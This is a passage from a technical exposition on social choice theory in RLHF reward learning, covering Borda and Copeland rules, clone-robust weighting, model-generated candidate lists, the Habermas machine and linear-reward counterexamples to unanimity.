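Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it ignores the size of majorities, so a response that wins by 51 to 49 gets as much credit as one that wins unanimously. It also does little to rank responses in a cycle. In the earlier example with 23 annotators, A, B and C each beat one rival, so with equal sampling they all get the same score. With unequal sampling, the result again depends on how often each response is drawn. If A makes up half of the draws and B and C a quarter each, C comes first because it beats A.

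Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can choose between these rules after collecting the data. Developers can compute either Borda or Copeland scores from a model that predicts the share of people who prefer one response to another. However, among rules that award points for each position in a person's ranking, Borda is essentially the only one that can be computed from these pairwise shares. For example, the shares don't determine how many people rank a response first.

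### From scores to the policy

Training multiplies the base policy's probability of each response, π₀(y), by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales to get π(y). The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is therefore larger for y than for y′ exactly when y has the higher Borda score. The most likely response need not be the Borda winner, because π(y) also depends on π₀(y).

Suppose annotators compared the three colours equally often, and the base policy outputs blue three times as often as red. When β = 1, red's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds against blue by 1.36, so the trained model still outputs blue about 2.2 times as often as red. When β = 0.1, the factor is about 21, and the model outputs red seven times as often as blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that a strong penalty just leaves the model somewhere between the Borda winner and an unaligned pretrained model. The objection is fair because, although the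 penalty limits the damage from a bad score, it does not tend to move the policy towards what the majority prefers.

### Does standard training respect majorities after all?

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though its rule can overrule majorities, because real datasets rarely contain the split votes that allow this. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Every recorded preference probability is then 0 or 1, as with majority labels, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. This rule puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and it reproduces the majority ranking if the majorities are consistent.

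The single-label assumption is fairly realistic, and most of the InstructGPT data fits it. Xiao and colleagues also require a label for every pair, which a dataset of ranked sets can provide within each set. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions only the single-label assumption when it summarises their result.

The weakness is that "majority" here means a majority of the recorded labels. With one label per pair, a Condorcet winner is a response that won all of its recorded comparisons, and it would be odd for any sensible fit to rank it below a response it beat. But this winner may not be the one that most people prefer. If a different random person judges each pair in the example of five people with favourite colours, blue beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Red always beats green, so it beats both rivals with probability 0.4.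 The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. Red is therefore the recorded Condorcet winner slightly more often than blue, even though a majority of the five people prefers blue to each rival.

If one person ranks the whole set, as the InstructGPT contractors did, the fitted reward for that prompt reproduces that person's ranking. In this example, it puts blue first 60% of the time. That is better for the majority, but the voting rule is a random dictatorship on each prompt rather than a majority vote.

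There is a further problem when a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand similar prompts each have one label for a similar pair of responses, about 600 labels might favour one kind of response and 400 the other. A model that treats the prompts alike will fit the 60%, not a thousand separate zeros and ones. This probably brings back the Borda rule, at least approximately, so the result seems a weak explanation of why RLHF works. (Restricting the reward function creates other problems, which can be worse than Borda's.)

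Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on annotators, and recommend majority labels if developers collect several judgements per pair. They also prove that training under their assumption can violate unanimity. If one annotator's choices among three responses form a cycle, all three get equal scores, even though the available labels for each pair all agree. They consider this unimportant because no ranking could respect all the labels in a cycle.

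### Matching preferences instead of choosing a winner

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should pick the majority's favourite at all. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, always giving the first ignores the minority completely. They propose three criteria for the distribution of responses instead:

- Preference matching: if some distribution reproduces every pairwise share, the model should use it. With two responses and a 60–40 split, it gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.
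- Preference equivalence: responses in symmetric positions should get equal probabilities, such as one third each in a perfectly balanced cycle of three.
- Group preference matching: divide people into groups that each have a matching distribution, then average these distributions, weighted by group size.

Standard reward learning satisfies the first two and fails the last. These results concern probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)), which the trained policy matches only if β = 1 and the base policy is uniform. For the five people and their colours, group matching gives blue 60%, red 40% and green 0%. With equal sampling, the Bradley–Terry scores give red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, so they put the smaller group's colour first and give some probability to green, which everyone ranks below red.

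Xiao and colleagues claim that the result of group matching does not depend on how one divides people into groups, but this doesn't seem to follow from their pairwise definition. For example, two people with opposite rankings of three responses split evenly on every pair. If they are treated as one group, each response gets one third, but if they are treated as two groups, each person's favourite gets half and the middle response gets nothing.

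In practice, Xiao and colleagues suggest skipping the division into groups and using the share of annotators who rank each response first. This is simple and seems fair enough for a short list, but developers cannot calculate first-choice shares from pairwise shares, so they would need to collect full rankings or at least first choices.

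## What happens when many candidates say the same thing?

In the colour example, red ranks above blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A developer can bring green below a fifth by adding copies of blue. With one red, one green and four copies of blue, all equally likely to be drawn, green's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If people are indifferent between the copies, blue has a Borda score of 0.533 and red 0.517, so standard reward learning ranks blue first.

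As a result, red's Bradley–Terry score goes from 0.31 above blue's to 0.07 below it. With β = 0.1, training used to multiply the odds of red against blue by about 21, and now it roughly halves them.

Four copies of red would also make blue win, by the same margin. A copy changes the mix of opponents without adding support to the response it repeats, and blue does slightly better than red against every opponent except green.

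### Independence of clones

Nicolaus Tideman proposed an axiom to address this problem in 1987. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone outside the set between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone leaves the result unchanged, except that if the removed clone had won, one of the remaining clones wins instead.

Plurality voting elects the candidate with the most first places, so adding a clone can change the winner by splitting a candidate's supporters. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. If a clone of a enters and takes 34 of the 62 first places, a keeps only 28 and b wins with 38.

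Under Borda, clones can help the candidate they resemble. Suppose 99 of 100 voters prefer a to b. Add 99 copies of b that everybody ranks just below b, such as the same answer with a typo. Then a wins 99 × 100 = 9,900 comparisons, but b wins 9,901, because all 100 voters prefer it to each of the 99 copies and one voter also prefers it to a. A lemma in *Obvious Independence of Clones* shows that however large a's lead is, enough copies of b can overturn it if at least one voter prefers b to a. This requires voters who reliably notice the typo. If they choose at random between b and its copies, a keeps its lead.

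Few rules satisfy the axiom, according to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026). The main ones that pick a single winner are instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, which compares candidates through chains of majority wins. Reward learning fails the axiom even when it is trained on majority labels. In the example with 23 annotators, A, B and C each beat one rival, but if a copy of B is added, A beats both B and the copy and comes first.

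### Near-copies in sampled text

Exact clones are rare in large elections because some voter will nearly always rank a third candidate between two similar ones. Near-copies are normal in sampled text, however, because a language model's probability concentrates around a small number of meanings and styles, as Halpern and colleagues explain. The same answer therefore appears in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of versions annotators see depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want.

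Developers can merge identical responses before training. They can also merge responses within some small distance of each other, but two responses just beyond that distance still count separately, even though they are nearly the same.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement than Tideman's. They place responses in a space where distance measures dissimilarity, for example the distance between embeddings, and assume that an annotator's utility changes at most in proportion to distance. Let r be the scores a method learns from a list of responses, and r* the scores it learns after someone adds a response y′ close to y. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that two conditions hold whenever y′ is within ε of y:

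- |r*(y) − r*(y′)| ≤ δ, so the two near-copies get almost the same score.
- |r*(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every z on the original list, so no existing score changes much.

The definition assumes that the data contains the true preference probabilities, so sampling error cannot cause the change. It also restricts changes in all the scores, whereas Tideman's axiom restricts only changes in the winner.

Standard reward learning meets the first condition, because scores rise with win rates and near-copies have nearly the same win rate. It fails the second. In a counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, 40% of annotators rank three responses a-b-c, 30% rank them c-a-b and 30% b-c-a. Their choices are noisy, so a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% and c beats a 55%. The average win rates are 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c.

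Adding a second copy of c changes a's rate to 0.510 and b's to 0.535. This puts b first, because b usually beats c while a usually loses to it. The copy is at distance zero from c, so the failure remains however small ε is.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose gives each response y a weight w(y), the share of the response space that is closer to y than to any other response on the list. The weighted fit minimises

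L(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

where the first sum covers all ordered pairs of responses. The resulting order is still a Borda order, but with a different comparison distribution. To draw an opponent, one picks a random point in the space and takes the nearest response on the list. How often the model writes a response no longer matters directly.

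For a small example, let the response space be the line from 0 to 1, with green at 0, red at 0.5 and blue at 1. The boundaries between their regions are halfway between neighbours, at 0.25 and 0.75. Now add three near-copies of blue:

| Response | Position | Weight with one blue | Weight with four blues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Near-copy of blue | 0.94 | – | 0.23 |
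| Near-copy of blue | 0.96 | – | 0.02 |
| Near-copy of blue | 0.98 | – | 0.02 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Green's weight is 0.25 in both cases, so if people treat the four blues alike, red's lead stays at 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.025 and red still comes first.

The proof for the general case uses the same idea. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles and very little from the others. Its win rates are also almost the same as that response's, so the loss and the scores that minimise it hardly change. Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted fit as approximating a fit on the entire response space, in which the nearest listed response represents each response that annotators never saw. When the listed responses are spread evenly over the space, the weighted and standard fits are the same.

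### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on generated text. The prompt was "Describe Paris", and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and played the annotators. Each answer focused on food, art or romance. The simulated annotators had one of three sets of tastes:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
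|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

For the original dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random for each comparison, possibly the same one twice, and had the model write an answer on each. For the cloned dataset, they added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly the same as food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. They then trained small neural networks to score the answers from their embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs.

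With standard training, romance had the highest average score on the original data and art had the highest on the cloned data. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. Procaccia and colleagues show the changes in charts, without numbers, but the Borda theorem predicts their direction. If annotators always followed their tastes and treated restaurants as food, romance's win rate would fall from 0.53 to 0.50 and art's would rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

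This confirms that the problem can persist when a neural network replaces separate scores, and that the weights can help even when each answer appears in only one comparison. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Procaccia and colleagues designed the tastes to form a majority cycle, and they acknowledge that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic. They also did not train a language model against either set of scores.

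### Dependence on the geometry

The weighted fit needs an embedding, a way to measure distance and a reference space, and each of these can change the winner. If the line in the colour example runs from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, green's weight falls to 0.125 and blue leads by 0.0375. If the line stays the same but the embedding puts red at 0.3, green's weight is 0.15 and blue leads by 0.025. Weighting stops the number of copies of blue from affecting the winner, but the result still depends on where a neural network places the three colours and how much empty space surrounds them.

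In the Paris experiment, the reference space was a high-dimensional cube. A random point in such a cube is probably far from the embedding of any sensible text, so the share of points nearest to an answer may be a poor measure of how distinctive that answer is. Procaccia and colleagues recognise that the cube may include many unreasonable answers. They repeated the test in a narrower space, containing only points whose coordinates were all within a factor of two of some observed answer's, and romance again came first on both datasets. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one prompt.

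The distance measure can also be wrong. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You can't take these two medicines together" differ by one word and may have similar embeddings, but people care a great deal about which one they get. A French answer and its English translation may be far apart, so that the same answer counts twice. Halpern and colleagues say that developers who use the method don't have to detect duplicates, but still have to specify when two responses count as close.

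In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study how to weight similar tasks in a benchmark. They object to the weights Procaccia and colleagues use because these can jump when two identical elements move slightly apart. On the line from 0 to 1, for example, two identical elements at 1 each get a weight of 0.125. If one of them moves to 0.99, its weight rises to 0.25 and the other's falls to 0.005.

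This matters less for reward learning than for benchmarks, because the two blues have almost the same win rates, so it makes little difference which one gets the weight. That holds only if the preference probabilities are accurate. In a real dataset, the response with nearly all the weight may be the one that annotators judged least often, so a few noisy choices could have a large effect.

No weighting can have every property one might want, either. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that if a weighting treats symmetric elements equally, and the total weight of a cluster barely changes when near-copies join it, then two elements can be arbitrarily close and still get very different weights. In their example, one element is far from three others that are close together. If two of those three are much closer to each other than to the third, they count almost as one, so they get about 1/8 each and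 the third gets about 1/4. If the three are equally far apart, each gets about 1/6. They prefer to treat near-copies alike, and require only that a new copy leave the weights of distant elements almost unchanged.

### Do clone-proof voting rules avoid the problem?

Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze ignore exact clones without any measure of distance. Delemazure tested how well this holds for imperfect clones, measuring imperfection by the share of voters who rank another candidate between the two clones and by the average number of candidates ranked between them. With four or more candidates, none of the three rules has a general guarantee for imperfect clones, however small either measure is. With three candidates, a weaker version of the guarantee holds if the share is small enough.

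Near-clones seem to cause fewer problems in real votes than in the worst case. Delemazure used data from Scottish local elections, figure skating judges and small deliberating juries. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under the three clone-proof rules.

Similarly, Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones do not affect maximal lotteries, but that approximate clones can, no matter how close the copies are. For example, suppose a new copy does exactly as well as the original against every other response, but a slim majority prefers it to the original. The copy then takes all of the original's probability. In this case the change is harmless, since users get essentially the same answer.

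### Should frequency count?

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of copies, so far treated here as a nuisance to remove, can carry information. They want to find statements that a divided group can accept. The Habermas machine, an existing system for this, samples statements from a language model and chooses among them with the Schulze rule, partly because the rule is clone-proof.

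Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and people regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 as a single candidate, so if 51% of people prefer the insult, it wins. Chooi and colleagues think the insult's rarity should count against it. Under their criterion, the proportional veto core, a group can block a statement if its members prefer a large enough share of the model's statements to that one, and larger groups need a smaller share. People who prefer the neutral statements can therefore block the insult if they make up more than 1% of the population.

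The example is a good objection to clone-proof rules, but it does not support Borda. The insult beats each neutral statement 51% of the time, while the neutral statements tie with one another, so the insult also has the highest Borda score. But its Bradley–Terry score is only 0.04 higher than theirs, and the base policy writes it 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model would write it about 1.5% of the time. In standard training, the insult stays rare mainly because of the penalty for leaving the base policy. A system that returned the highest-scoring response would choose the insult.

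Chooi and colleagues can't really remove frequency altogether, because a "share of the alternatives" has no meaning until someone decides how to measure it. Procaccia and colleagues also need a measure, and use volume in the embedding space. If the insult took up half of that space and the neutral statements the other half, the people who prefer the neutral statements could block the insult only if they were a majority. The minority would lose its protection because the insult is unlike everything else the model writes.

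The measure Chooi and colleagues use has the opposite weakness. If the model wrote the insult 99 times out of 100, the minority would have much less power to block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest generating each statement by drawing a random voter's characteristics and having the model answer from that person's perspective. If the model does this accurately, a statement's frequency is evidence of how many people in the population would make it.

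Repetition can also be evidence when there is a correct answer. If a model works through a sum 100 times and gets the same result 80 times, that is some reason to trust the result, unless the attempts share a mistake. But standard reward learning does not use repetition this way, and in the colour example, copies of red made red lose.

The number of similar responses should probably have little influence on the scores if a developer could change it by altering the sampling settings, without any change in people's views. This is the case in most preference datasets. But when each person writes one statement, 40 similar statements out of 100 are closer to 40 votes, and merging them would discard information about what people want.

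## Who writes the candidates, and can that decide the result?

In current training recipes, language models write nearly all the responses being compared, and they often judge them too. Developers choose which models write, how many responses to draw and which to throw away. These choices can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change.

### A documented recipe

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, describes its whole pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025). The preference data for its chat model covers about 260,000 prompts. One of the two main kinds of data comes from a judged list:

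1. For each prompt, the developers draw four responses from a pool of 22 models. Exactly two come from a group of seven smaller or older models.
2. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, rates all four.
3. The best response becomes the preferred one, the worst becomes the rejected one, and the other two drop out.
4. For ordinary chat, the developers limit the difference in length within a pair to 100 tokens, because the judge tends to favour long answers.

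In the other kind, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family writes the rejected one. No judge compares the two, so the larger model's response counts as preferred even when the smaller model's is better.

Neither procedure has any voters, unless GPT-4.1 counts as one. The weak models are included so that their responses will be rejected. When the developers first updated their judged data, most of the models in the pool were strong, and the trained model averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, about the same as with their older data. Putting weak models on every list raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Adding the pairs made without a judge raised it to 60.4. Choosing pairs this way makes sense if the goal is capability, but it probably discards the most interesting pairs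 for social choice, because people are more likely to disagree about two good answers than about a good one and a bad one.

After this stage comes reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes all the candidates. It gives eight answers to each prompt. A program checks the answers to mathematical and coding problems, and another language model scores open-ended chat between 0 and 1. Training then uses each answer's advantage:

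A(yᵢ) = r(x, yᵢ) − the average score of the eight answers

An answer that scores 0.7 becomes more likely if the group averages 0.6 and less likely if it averages 0.8. If all eight answers get the same score, the developers drop the group because it provides no signal. They also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy.

OpenAI was already letting the model in training supply candidates when it built InstructGPT. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a round of direct preference optimization in which GPT-4o judged responses from two OpenAI models and from Phi-4 itself.

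### The feedback loop

When a model supplies its own candidates, each round of aggregation affects the next list. The example of five people and three colours shows how this can change the winner. Suppose the model starts by writing red, blue and green equally often. In each round, the developers use the model's responses as the comparison distribution, fit new Bradley–Terry scores to the same five people's preferences, and train with β = 1, using the current model as the base policy.

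| | Red | Blue | Green | Top score in the next fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | Red, by 0.31 |
| After one round | 51% | 38% | 11% | Blue, by 0.19 |
| After two rounds | 52% | 46% | 2% | Blue, by 0.36 |
| After three rounds | 44% | 56% | under 1% | Blue, by 0.40 |

Training on the first result makes green rare, which removes red's advantage. Here the loop eventually favours blue, the Condorcet winner, but only because blue stays common enough to appear among the candidates. With β = 0.1, one round leaves blue at about 4.5% of responses, so only about one in six lists of four responses would include it. If blue never appears again, no comparison can increase its share.

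The loop also magnifies ordinary majorities. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses, and the model starts out writing both equally often. With β = 1, the majority's response makes up 70% of the model's output after one round, 93% after three and 99% after five. A list of four responses would include both kinds 75%, 26% and 6% of the time after those same rounds. People still disagree as much as before, but the data gives them fewer chances to show it. If the developers kept the original base policy in the penalty, the share would stay at 70%.

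*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, another 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues, introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences have virtually no effect on the trained model. They attribute collapse to the penalty for diverging from the base policy, which can bias the result even when the reward model represents minority preferences correctly. Collapse can therefore happen without a loop, although a loop can make it worse.

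In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found some direct evidence of narrowing. They followed two families of models with 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and the models' short stories became more predictable. When the same models judged pairs of stories, training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point on the best estimate, with an upper bound of about five points for the pairs that differed most. So a trained judge may not add much to this kind of narrowing, at least for small models and short stories. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared.

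Preference training can narrow a model's output without removing useful answers. In *Olmo 3*, it made the reasoning model's output less random, yet the model became more likely to solve a competition math problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. Such problems have correct answers, though, so this result is little evidence about whether a model still writes the responses that different groups want.

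### Preferences that never reach the data

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem by comparing what people choose with what models write. In one example, the prompt is "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious answer, annotators who want it rarely get the chance to choose it.

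The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples meant to represent each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers selected the other three to include two opposite values and a balance between them. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

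In every country, the average person was close to the middle, but many people fell into each of the four possible combinations. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

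The 41% is a rough measure. It describes where people's average choices lie, not how many people would be unhappy with a typical answer. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama response, so it underweights people who were content with the usual style. The comparison still shows that the models rarely write some responses that many people choose when offered them.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, and can vary the wording without varying the values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write together four responses "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows, for each value, how often at least one response in a list of four expressed it, averaged over the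 models.

| Value | Four independent samples | Four written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Another experiment tested whether a model could learn these values from the data. It used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, with three different sets of candidates: independent samples from one model, the original responses from the 21 models, and four varied responses that one model wrote together. A GPT-4o judge picked the response closest to a given value. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the models they started from only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. Those fine-tuned on the third set won around 70–90% of the time.

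Strikingly, one model asked for variety did better than 21 models sampled separately. But the same judge picked the training labels and assessed the results, and it agreed with human labels on only 86% of comparisons for one dimension and 78% for the other. More distinct responses are probably easier for it to label correctly, which could account for part of the gain. The experiment shows that a model can learn a particular value from varied lists, but it doesn't test what happens when training has to combine the preferences of people who hold different values.

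The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first prompt in each conversation, a model writes three responses together and Llama adds its default answer. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate preference probabilities for a single prompt instead of relying on one person's choice. In later turns of PRISM, by contrast, all the candidates come from the model whose first answer the person preferred.

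Varied sampling doesn't make the list neutral. The model still determines which values count as diverse, and a disagreement missing from its responses will stay hidden. The list also contains more unusual responses than the model would normally write, which changes the comparison distribution and therefore the Borda scores.

### What voting theory knows about changing lists

An example from Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, shows how much control an author of candidates can have. Eleven voters rank four candidates:

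| Number of voters | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | C | B |
| Second choice | C | C | A | D |
| Third choice | B | D | B | A |
| Fourth choice | D | B | D | C |

Borda gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another. On the full list B wins, but removing D makes A win, and adding a candidate E that every voter ranks just below C makes C win:

| List | A | B | C | D | E |
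|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 19 | 20 | 16 | 11 | – |
| Without D | 13 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| With E | 26 | 25 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

A is the Condorcet winner on all three lists.

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied this kind of influence, which they called control. Their organiser knows how everybody votes and wants to make a particular candidate win by adding others from a pool. Under plurality voting, choosing which candidates to add is computationally hard in the worst case. Under a rule that elects a Condorcet winner or nobody, adding candidates can never make a losing candidate win. If a majority prefers A to C, then C cannot win, and adding other candidates doesn't change that preference. A new candidate can only stop A from winning, by beating it.

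Yann Chevaleyre and colleagues asked in 2012 which existing candidates could still win after k new ones arrive, if voters might rank the newcomers anywhere. For Borda the answer is easy to derive. The best case for x is that every voter ranks all the newcomers just below it. Then x gains k points from each voter, and a rival y gains k points only from the voters who rank y above x. So x can finish first, perhaps tied, exactly when, for every rival y,

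S(y) − S(x) ≤ k · N(x, y)

where S is the current Borda score and N(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y. In the example, C needs one newcomer. Even D, which is last, can tie for first with nine and win alone with ten.

This result carries over to language models almost directly. A model can write a slightly worse version of x, which most people will rank just below x, whereas real politicians can't choose where voters will rank them. The hardness result offers less protection, because it concerns the most difficult cases with a fixed pool, and a model can keep writing new candidates until something works.

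A related theorem concerns candidates who have their own preferences about the winner. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that, with at least three candidates, every rule that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship has some case in which a losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. In preference learning, the company that supplies a response might care which one wins. The theorem is about rules that return a single winner, so it applies more directly to a system that picks the best of several responses than to a policy that draws its answers at random.

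Such cases seem to be rare in politics. Flanigan and Volić report that, in a database of about 3,000 real elections, losing candidates hardly ever changed the result under instant runoff or Condorcet methods, and that both did much better than Borda. This is a good argument for those rules, but the candidates were politicians, and nobody could easily add hundreds more.

None of these rules protects against a missing candidate. If a model never writes the response that would have beaten all the others, the votes contain no information about it.

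### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas machine, the consensus-finding system mentioned earlier, and Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a group first write their own opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. As Chooi and colleagues explain, the choice of a statement then involves two votes:

1. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system keeps the winner.
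2. The system does this four times, and the members themselves rank the four winners.

Both votes use Schulze's rule, which can produce a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. The rule compares chains in which each candidate beats the next by a majority, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest majority. Candidate a finishes ahead of b if the strongest chain from a to b is stronger than the strongest chain from b to a.

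In the earlier cycle with 23 annotators, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13 and C beats A with 15. The only chain from A to B is the direct one, with strength 12. The chain from B to A runs through C, with majorities of 13 and 15, so its strength is 13 and B is ahead of A. B is also ahead of C, by 13 to 12, because the chain from C to B runs through A and includes the majority of 12. B therefore wins. When a Condorcet winner exists, Schulze's rule always chooses it.

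The 5,734 participants in the trials preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues repeated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in Britain. They also used text embeddings to compare the winning statements with the members' opinions, and found that minority opinions had a noticeable influence. Chooi and colleagues point out that this is true only on average, and that Schulze's rule does not guarantee it.

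These results show that people preferred the statements they got to those human mediators wrote, but not how those statements compare with the ones they never saw. The four runs produce 64 statements, and the members see four. The other 60 lose a vote in which no person takes part, so if the second model misjudges someone's preferences, that person cannot correct the mistake.

Luck determines whether a kind of statement that the first model rarely writes appears among the candidates. Suppose a narrow majority prefers one kind of statement to all others, like the insult in the earlier example, and 1% of the model's statements are of that kind. At least one will appear among the 64 candidates about 47% of the time. If the predictions are accurate, it wins its own run and then the final vote. The other 53% of the time, nobody can choose it because it isn't a candidate. The same people with the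 same opinions would therefore get different results in different sessions, and the voting rule has no influence over which result they get.

The members have some indirect control over the list, because the model drafts statements from their opinions and, after the first result, uses their criticisms to draft new ones. But they cannot put their own statements to the vote. If two members agreed on a compromise that the model never wrote, the group could not choose it, even if everyone would have ranked it first.

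## What changes when the reward must score responses nobody compared?

Fitting a free score to each listed response gives no score for any other response. But a policy in training keeps producing new responses, which the reward model must also score. Developers therefore use a function whose parameters are shared by all responses, so changing a parameter to correct one score changes many others. As a result, standard training can rank a response below another that every annotator likes less, which cannot happen with free scores.

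### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study the simplest version of this problem, which they call linear social choice. Each response y has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(y), and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

As in Dai and Fleisig's model, each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of their features, using personal weights that nobody observes. Training chooses only the weights θ, and the resulting reward can score any text that has a feature vector. Halpern and colleagues explain that this corresponds to removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, freezing the rest, and training a linear layer on top.

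Using the same weights to score every response rules out most rankings. Ten responses can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but a linear reward with two features can produce at most 90 of those rankings.

The theorem covers every method that chooses θ to minimise a loss of the form

L(θ) = Σ n(y ≻ y′) · ℓ( r(y′) − r(y) )

where n(y ≻ y′) is the number of annotators who prefer y to y′, and the sum covers all ordered pairs. Setting ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) gives the Bradley–Terry loss. Ge and colleagues prove that if ℓ is convex, never decreases and takes some value below ℓ(0), the method can violate unanimity. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the method to return the majority's ranking whenever a consistent one exists and some linear reward can produce it. The published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, according to Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom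 Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, but they say that correcting it restores the result.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

The counterexample from Ge and colleagues has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four are enough. Here is a version with four, in which the features are ratings for helpfulness and safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
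| a | 40 | 0 |
| b | 39 | 20 |
| c | 0 | 40 |
| d | 1 | 44 |

Four annotators care only about helpfulness, so they rank the responses a-b-d-c. A fifth cares only about safety and ranks them d-c-b-a. All five prefer d to c, since d is better on both features.

The Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of about 0.020 and safety about −0.020. Relative to c, response a scores 1.61, b scores 1.19 and d scores −0.06. The reward model therefore ranks d last and penalises safety, although no annotator dislikes safety.

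A reader can check this fit with the table below by multiplying each pair's difference in a feature by the predicted share minus the actual share, then adding the six results. At the minimum, this sum is zero for each feature.

| Pair | Helpfulness difference | Safety difference | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | −20 | 80% | 60.3% |
| a over c | 40 | −40 | 80% | 83.3% |
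| b over c | 39 | −20 | 80% | 76.6% |
| a over d | 39 | −44 | 80% | 84.1% |
| b over d | 38 | −24 | 80% | 77.7% |
| d over c | 1 | 4 | 100% | 48.5% |

Four annotators choose a over b because it has one more point of helpfulness, but the data records neither their reason nor how close the choice was. To match their votes, the fitted reward has to score a above b. Getting a lead of 0.4 from helpfulness alone would take a weight of 0.4, and c would then score 16 points below a. The fifth annotator prefers c to a, so that one vote would add about 16 to the loss. A weight of −0.02 on safety produces the same lead over b while adding much less to the loss. Response d then scores below c, because its four extra points of safety lower its score by more than its extra point of helpfulness raises it.

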